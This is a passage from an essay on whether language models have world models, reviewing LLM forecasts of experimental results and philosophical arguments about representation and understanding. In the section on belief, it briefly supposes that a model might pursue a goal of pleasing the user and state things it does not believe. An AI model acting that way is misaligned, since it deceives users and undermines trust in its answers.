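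*The AI interviewer* summarizes two other studies. In one, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another (for instance, a message persuades young people but not old ones). The other study reports about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. In studies it hadn't trained on, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training. Matching the distribution is useful for simulating a survey, but *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that it doesn't show a model can predict how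 much a treatment changes people's answers. Suppose 60% of people support a policy when they haven't read a message about it, and 63% support it when they have. A model that predicts 61% for both groups is within two points of each figure, but it predicts that the message has no effect.

### The size of the error in economics

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most informative test of recent models. Economists often register a description of a trial before they know its results. Vivalt gave these descriptions to six models that had no internet access and compared their forecasts with 1,459 effects in 36 papers that came out in 2026. Nearly all the studies were randomised.

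Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, an error of 0.1 would be 1.5 points. The table covers the 862 effects, from 21 papers, that became public after the training cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, the newest model.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
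| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | Not reported | Not reported | 0.040 |

The median error is small partly because most of the effects are small, so the comparison with the other two forecasts is more informative. Astra's average squared error was 39% lower than the error from always guessing the average effect.

Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because each trial has a limited number of participants, so its result is partly luck. Where the papers gave enough information, Vivalt subtracted the error expected from luck. This reduced Astra's average squared error to 0.015, less than half the 0.032 for guessing the average. Four other recent models did almost as well as Astra on the same papers, but the older GPT-5.1 did clearly worse.

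The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same effects, so the study doesn't show whether the models did better than economists. The sample may also be easier to forecast than usual. The original descriptions yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no clearly matching result in the papers. Studies with long, detailed descriptions were more likely to be included, and the models tended to forecast these better.

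### Forecasting neuroscience and AI research

Language models have outperformed experts in two other fields, though both tests only required a choice between two options. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from papers published in 2023 and made a copy of each with changed results, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases". Language models and neuroscientists then had to pick the original from each pair. The 15 models averaged 81% and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%. Neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an item got 66%.

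The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the two abstracts and counted the more probable one as its choice, rather than asking the model for an answer. This is close to what the models were trained to do, while the neuroscientists had to reason about an unfamiliar study. Many neuroscience findings also describe correlations in the brain rather than the effects of interventions, so the result is only partly evidence about predicting the effects of actions.

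In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from an AI paper did better on a set of tests. They trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right on 64%, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 49%. That difference is only seven pairs, and a group made up of the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, got 60%.

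Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing. However, a model had to pick the right idea with the two ideas in either order, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%. The untrained models may have had some ability to predict results, but much less than the trained one.

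*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested current language models on numerical forecasts. Three language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, then made each change and trained the resulting model. Five language models forecast the new score from the old score, the program and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49 between its forecasts and the results, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Kimi K3 did worst, with an *R*² of 0.13 and 69% of directions correct. Opus 5.5's *R*² ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds in photographs to 0.94 for detecting abusive comments.

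This test comes closer than a trial on people to asking about an individual case, because the researchers had scores for the same program with and without the change. The models also seem to have used the details of each change. The three strongest did somewhat worse when the prompt described the idea but left out the edited code, though the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score actually changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But good forecasts would also show this pattern, because large changes are usually partly unpredictable and a good forecast leaves out the unpredictable part. Someone using the forecasts would want to know the average real change for a given prediction, which the published figures imply is about 0.8 times the prediction (the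 *R*² of 0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). By this measure, Opus 5.5's forecasts were slightly too large.

### Results the models may have seen

If a model has already read the result of an experiment, its forecast is not evidence that it can predict results. This problem, called leakage, is harder to rule out than it seems, because researchers often present findings in talks, abstracts and news stories long before the paper is published.

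The simplest safeguard is to use results that came out after the model's training data ended. In the social science study, GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of experiments that nobody had published or posted by then. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures and asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study but some for papers that Vivalt had excluded because their results were already public, so there is a real risk that models remember published results. Vivalt then removed up to half the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, and the forecasts for the remaining papers still beat using the average effect as the forecast.

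Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none, although the same method did detect that they had memorised the Gettysburg Address. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items also did better than the experts.

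The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Researchers write the opening sentences of an abstract after they know the result, so a paper that found that a brain region matters for memory will probably introduce the region by mentioning memory. Because the altered abstracts kept these sentences, the models may have used hints that no one would have before the experiment. Economists write their registrations in advance, which largely avoids this problem. Some registrations include results from a pilot study, but leaving those papers out made little difference to Vivalt's findings.

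Researchers can avoid leaked results by using unpublished experiments. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 64% of comparisons drawn from 35 unpublished ideas and 77% of those drawn from published ones. Leakage might explain some of the drop, but the sample was small and the unpublished ideas were of a different kind, many of them from an AI system. Bansal and colleagues ran all their experiments themselves, but their tasks came from old public competitions, so the models may have been trained on reports of which methods worked well on the same data.

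### Knowing which results are usual

Even without leakage, a model could forecast well by using patterns in what researchers usually find. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) used ordinary statistical models to predict whether an experiment would give the same result when other scientists repeated it. These models contained no information about how people behave, yet their predictions were right about 70% of the time, similar to the combined judgment of other scientists.

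The newer studies rule out the crudest versions of this explanation. Vivalt's models did much better than guessing the average effect. In the neuroscience test, accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the sentences with altered results, and also fell when the surrounding sentences came from other studies in the same subfield. The models must therefore have used information about the particular study.

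A model could often predict which idea won in an AI paper by picking the newer one, because papers usually report that their new method beats the old ones. But Wen and colleagues' system was about equally accurate when the newer idea lost, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. Still, the system seems to recognise patterns more than it works out why an idea would succeed. Training on only the outcomes of earlier comparisons raised its accuracy to 77%, whereas training on written reasoning as well left it at 48%. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues found that more reasoning improved newer models' predictions, raising Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49.

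None of these checks rules out that a model relies on more detailed regularities, such as that reminders usually raise attendance at appointments by a few percentage points. A forecast based on such a regularity still predicts the effect of an intervention, and doctors make similar forecasts when they expect a new drug to work about as well as closely related ones. Such forecasts are therefore some evidence of a world model in the behavioural sense, but they would cover only treatments that resemble ones people have already tested.

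GPT-4's difficulty with interactions may reflect this limit, because one can know that a message usually works without knowing for whom it will fail. But interactions are also harder to measure, so some of the original findings may have been wrong. A better test would use trials designed so that the likely mechanism would produce the opposite of the usual result. For example, reminders might reduce attendance at a clinic if they also tell patients how easy it is to cancel. If models predicted such reversals before anyone ran the trials, familiarity with the usual results would not be enough to explain their success.

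## Arguments over whether competence implies an internal model

If a language model kept predicting surprising trial results correctly, most people would conclude that something inside it represented how patients behave. This is an inference to the best explanation of its success. It relies on other explanations becoming implausible once a system succeeds in enough new cases. Its conclusion is weaker than that of the theorems about competent agents, which rule out success without an internal model.

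*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explains the appeal of inferring an internal model from competence with the example of a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder. We could explain each trip by a different sequence of nerve signals. But if the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers every trip, including those it hasn't made yet.

### A machine that looks up its answers

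In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user's second sentence, it picks from the conversations that match all three lines so far. It can reply sensibly to anything the user types during the hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

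A similar table could answer every what-if question about the glass in the kitchen without representing the glass. So no number of correct answers logically guarantees an internal model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treats Block's machine as a null hypothesis about language models that the evidence has to rule out.

### How big the table would be

The simplest evidence against a table is its size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token sequences is

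50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a network can store. They trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number that training adjusts). At that rate, a network with a trillion parameters could store about 3.6 trillion bits.

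The table could leave out most of the 10⁹⁴ sequences because they are nonsense. Block allowed for this in his own figures by starting from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and assuming, arbitrarily as he admitted, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense.

| What the table covers | Entries |
|---|---|
| Every 20-token sequence | 10⁹⁴ |
| Every sensible 20-word sentence | 10¹⁵ |
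| Every pair of such sentences | 10³⁰ |
| Every series of 100, about an hour's conversation | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

Even at one bit per entry, the sensible sentences alone would need nearly 300 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter network. Morris and colleagues measured much smaller networks, but a table of conversations would fit only if their capacity estimate were too low by an enormous factor.

Block replied to this objection that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But the argument from competence is about real networks, which can't be tables of this kind.

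A lookup table also has no answers to questions that its makers left out. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. Its training data could have included those codes from the internet, so the researchers changed all of them in a way that preserved the relations between the colours. The figure was then 36%, compared with 13% when they assigned the codes at random.

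A table that matches inputs loosely could handle some new ones. One of Yetman's examples is a translation program that groups English words by the letter pairs they contain. Given "kitty" for the first time, it returns the French word for "kitten". Yetman argues that these groupings are representations of the input. But they represent how words are spelled rather than what they refer to, so such a program could have representations without a world model.

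### A very large set of rules

The size argument doesn't rule out heuristics. A single rule, such as "a glass breaks when it falls onto tiles", applies to an unlimited number of sentences. If each rule took 1,000 bits to store, a trillion-parameter network could hold 3.6 billion of them.

Block similarly suggested that a machine that only had to converse as well as most people could combine a smaller table with a "bag of tricks". He was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which looked for words such as "father" and replied with a stock remark. Block thought such tricks could only postpone the explosion in the table's size, but that this might be enough.

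A sceptic can therefore accept that language models aren't tables and still deny that they have world models. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe one such view in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. It holds that language models interpolate, meaning they handle new cases that are similar enough to their training examples, but don't reliably extrapolate to cases that aren't. The local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT show that a network can do a lot with heuristics.

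### A difference of kind or of degree

Suppose a network has learned that a glass breaks when it falls from a table onto tiles and survives when it falls onto carpet, and someone asks it about a tiled floor on the Moon. A glass that falls 75 centimetres lands at about 3.8 metres per second on Earth but 1.6 on the Moon, the same speed as after a 12-centimetre fall on Earth. A network that represents gravity, height and hardness, and how they combine, can work out that the landing is gentler. A network with only the two rules would predict that the glass breaks. It could learn a third rule for the Moon, but it would need more rules for other heights and floors there.

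This example suggests that models and heuristics differ in kind. In a model, changing one quantity, such as gravity, changes every prediction that depends on it, whereas separate rules have to be corrected one by one. Five factors that can each take ten values have 100,000 combinations. Separate rules might have to cover each combination, while a model needs only the five factors and a way of combining them. Mitchell doubts that Othello-GPT's rules could adapt to a larger board, which fits this view.

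The alternative is that heuristics and models differ in degree. Craik said that every working model breaks down somewhere, and even Newton's law of gravitation gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. As a network's heuristics cover more factors and share more of their parts, they might gradually become a model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), similarly treat representation in general as a matter of degree. They grant that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree, but think that language models meet them much better.

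| Test | If the difference is one of kind | If it is one of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Combine several familiar changes | A model copes, while heuristics fail abruptly | Accuracy falls gradually as changes are added |
| Continue training | Accuracy on new cases jumps when a model forms | Accuracy on new cases rises steadily |
| Edit one quantity inside the network | All the predictions that depend on it change, or very few do | Some share of them changes, and the share varies between networks |

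An experiment Goldstein and Levinstein describe supports the view that memorizing answers differs in kind from computing them. A small network learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. At first it memorized its training examples and did badly on others. After much more training, it no longer relied on the memorized answers and instead used a general method that maps the numbers onto a circle and adds them there.

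Larger networks often seem to mix general methods with heuristics. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that factual knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it when the two conflict. If one network can contain both a general method and heuristics that interfere with it, both views could be partly right, because two mechanisms may differ in kind while two whole networks differ in how often the general mechanism determines the answer.

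### When an internal state counts as a representation

An internal model has to represent something. Engineers often call any activations that depend on the input a representation, but most philosophers require more. Millière and Buckner identify two main conditions in philosophical theories: an internal state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information.

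A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, set off the same nerve cells in a frog. The cells' activity might mean "fly", in which case it is wrong when a bee triggers it, or it might mean "fly or bee", in which case it is never wrong. Many theories decide between these by asking what the activity is for. On these theories, it means "fly" if natural selection preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies. In a neural network, training could play the role of natural selection.

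Millière and Buckner, adapting a definition from Yildirim and Paul, define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of the things, relations or processes in a system's environment and affects the system's behaviour. A street map preserves structure because places that are close together in the city are close together on the map. The definition also requires the system's success to depend on this match, because matching structures are easy to find, as Thobani's bicycle spring showed. Yetman similarly points out that someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map but not the information in it.

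Millière and Buckner think that Othello-GPT meets this minimal definition. They also describe two stricter ones. The first requires the representations to satisfy the constraints of the whole domain, which a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules may not do. The second requires a system to be able to run its model "offline" to simulate possible futures and evaluate counterfactuals. They know of no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates future moves.

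When a network makes a mistake, researchers can test whether its internal state was wrong in the corresponding way, then correct the state and see whether the mistake disappears. The taxi network trained on random walks partly passed this test, because strengthening its internal representation of the true location prevented most of its failed rides. The chess networks that played hostile opponents mostly failed it, at least in their last layer, where the board was usually correct even when the move was illegal.

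### Representation without belief

Goldstein and Levinstein set out five conditions that theories of representation impose. A system's internal states must carry information, affect its behaviour, support recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. They argue that language models meet all five and therefore represent the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, which would require stable dispositions to act towards goals. The main difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can produce a very different answer. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. The second reply is hard to test by asking the model questions, because any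 inconsistent answer could count as a lie.

Examining the internals of language models hasn't settled the matter either. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they had probably detected something that often accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Cappelen and Dever think this kind of internal evidence is unnecessary. They argue that we reliably recognize when a chatbot answers a question, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs.

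A world model doesn't require belief. The reader of a novel can keep track of a glass on a table and predict what will happen to it without believing that the glass exists. A language model could do the same, so doubting that it has beliefs isn't by itself a reason to doubt that it has a world model.

### Models of text and models of the world

A model trained only on text reads sentences about glasses but never encounters a glass. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models therefore imitate people's simplified picture of the world, as reflected in their writing, rather than the world itself. According to *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), predicting the next token means modelling observations, not the hidden states behind them. But the same paper also reports extracting a simulator from text alone, which shows that a text can contain enough information to reconstruct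 such states.

The usual reply is that text carries information about its causes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes a network's activations. A signal can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. A barometer's reading carries information about a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

Shai and colleagues trained networks on symbols from a process with hidden states, each of which made some symbols more likely than others. The networks received only the symbols, but their activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, in the geometric pattern that theory predicts for an ideal observer. The activations also encoded information about symbols beyond the next one. This is good evidence that predicting symbols can lead a network to represent what produces them. Ordinary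 text is a harder case because it has many causes, including its writers' mistakes.

The philosophers' conditions require a representation to have the function of tracking the world, in addition to carrying information about it. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't obviously give its representations this function, since a popular falsehood can be easier to predict than the truth. Mollo and Millière argue that later training can do so by rewarding factual accuracy. Training that rewards code for running correctly seems an even clearer case, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone has written.

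The two views also imply different errors. A system that modelled only people's beliefs about the world should repeat mistakes that nearly every writer makes and be unable to predict what nobody yet knows. Successful forecasts of new experiments count against the strictest version of that view but don't refute it, because combining many people's partial beliefs can also produce a good forecast.

The blog post *LLMs are world models* argues that written language is itself a world, and that the text so far is its state. On this view, language models have a world model almost by definition, but that doesn't show whether they can predict how a physical object, such as a glass, will behave.

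### What the internal claim adds

Some people think the behavioural sense is enough. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) argues that probing a system's internal state provides no useful information beyond its observed competence in answering questions. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes.

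Nobody can test a system's predictions under every relevant change to a scenario. A scenario with 30 facts that could each be true or false has more than a billion versions, and researchers can test a few thousand of them. Their expectations for the rest should depend on how the system works, so looking inside it could improve their forecasts of its answers. It wouldn't improve those forecasts if the system's predictions held under every relevant change.

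In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He seems to be a genius. Anyone who knows his method can predict that he would be helpless against a single grandmaster, but watching more of his double matches would never reveal that weakness.

Tang and colleagues used a shortcut they had found in language models to predict which new texts about boxes would mislead the models. Similarly, if we knew whether a network continues ellipses or calculates forces, we could predict how it would respond to a change in the star's mass. Millière and Buckner say that even an approximate account of a network's algorithm can be valuable if it helps predict how the network will respond to new inputs and edits.

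Someone who prefers the behavioural sense can accept all this by treating discoveries about a network's activations as evidence of how it would behave. The remaining disagreement is then mostly about what to call a world model. But this defence of the internal claim applies only when the claim helps predict behaviour. If a probe finds a map in a network and editing the map doesn't change the network's output, the map doesn't help predict what the network will do.

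### World models and understanding

A system could also have an excellent world model and still not understand the world. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It could reproduce a philosopher's replies, but Block thinks it would be calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and calls any world model "a representation without a practice", whose significance depends entirely on human interpretation. This claim seems too strong when a network uses the representation to choose its own actions, though such use may still not amount to understanding.

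In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking states and the rules by which they change doesn't amount to human understanding, though they don't claim that AI can't understand. Their first example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer that tests whether a number is prime, made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Someone enters 641 by lining up 641 dominoes, and one domino, on the path that signals a divisor, never falls. In a world model that tracks the dominoes, the explanation is that none of its neighbours fell, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

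Their second example is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Their third example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Someone could picture the electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi, following Karl Popper, think this person wouldn't understand the theory.

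One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can be as abstract as we like, we can describe any kind of understanding as a world model, and the idea can't be refuted. One published review of *Beyond World Models* calls this argument circular because the paper defines world models narrowly and then finds them too narrow. Gupta and Pruthi responded that they had used the same level of abstraction as earlier research.

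The reviewer's objection seems right, because researchers can test whether a system represents something abstract. A system that represents primality should predict, without simulating any dominoes, that the domino will also stay up for 643 but fall for 645. Changing its representation from "prime" to "not prime" should reverse the prediction. Othello-GPT's board is also an abstraction, since it leaves out everything about a real board except the discs.

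Bohr's theory is a harder case, because the person lacks an understanding of why Bohr proposed fixed orbits, rather than a fact about electrons. This gap still affects which counterfactual questions the person can answer. Someone who understands Bohr's reasons can say whether he would have needed fixed orbits if hot hydrogen had given off light of every colour. To answer that, a system would need a model of the scientific problem Bohr faced as well as a model of the atom.
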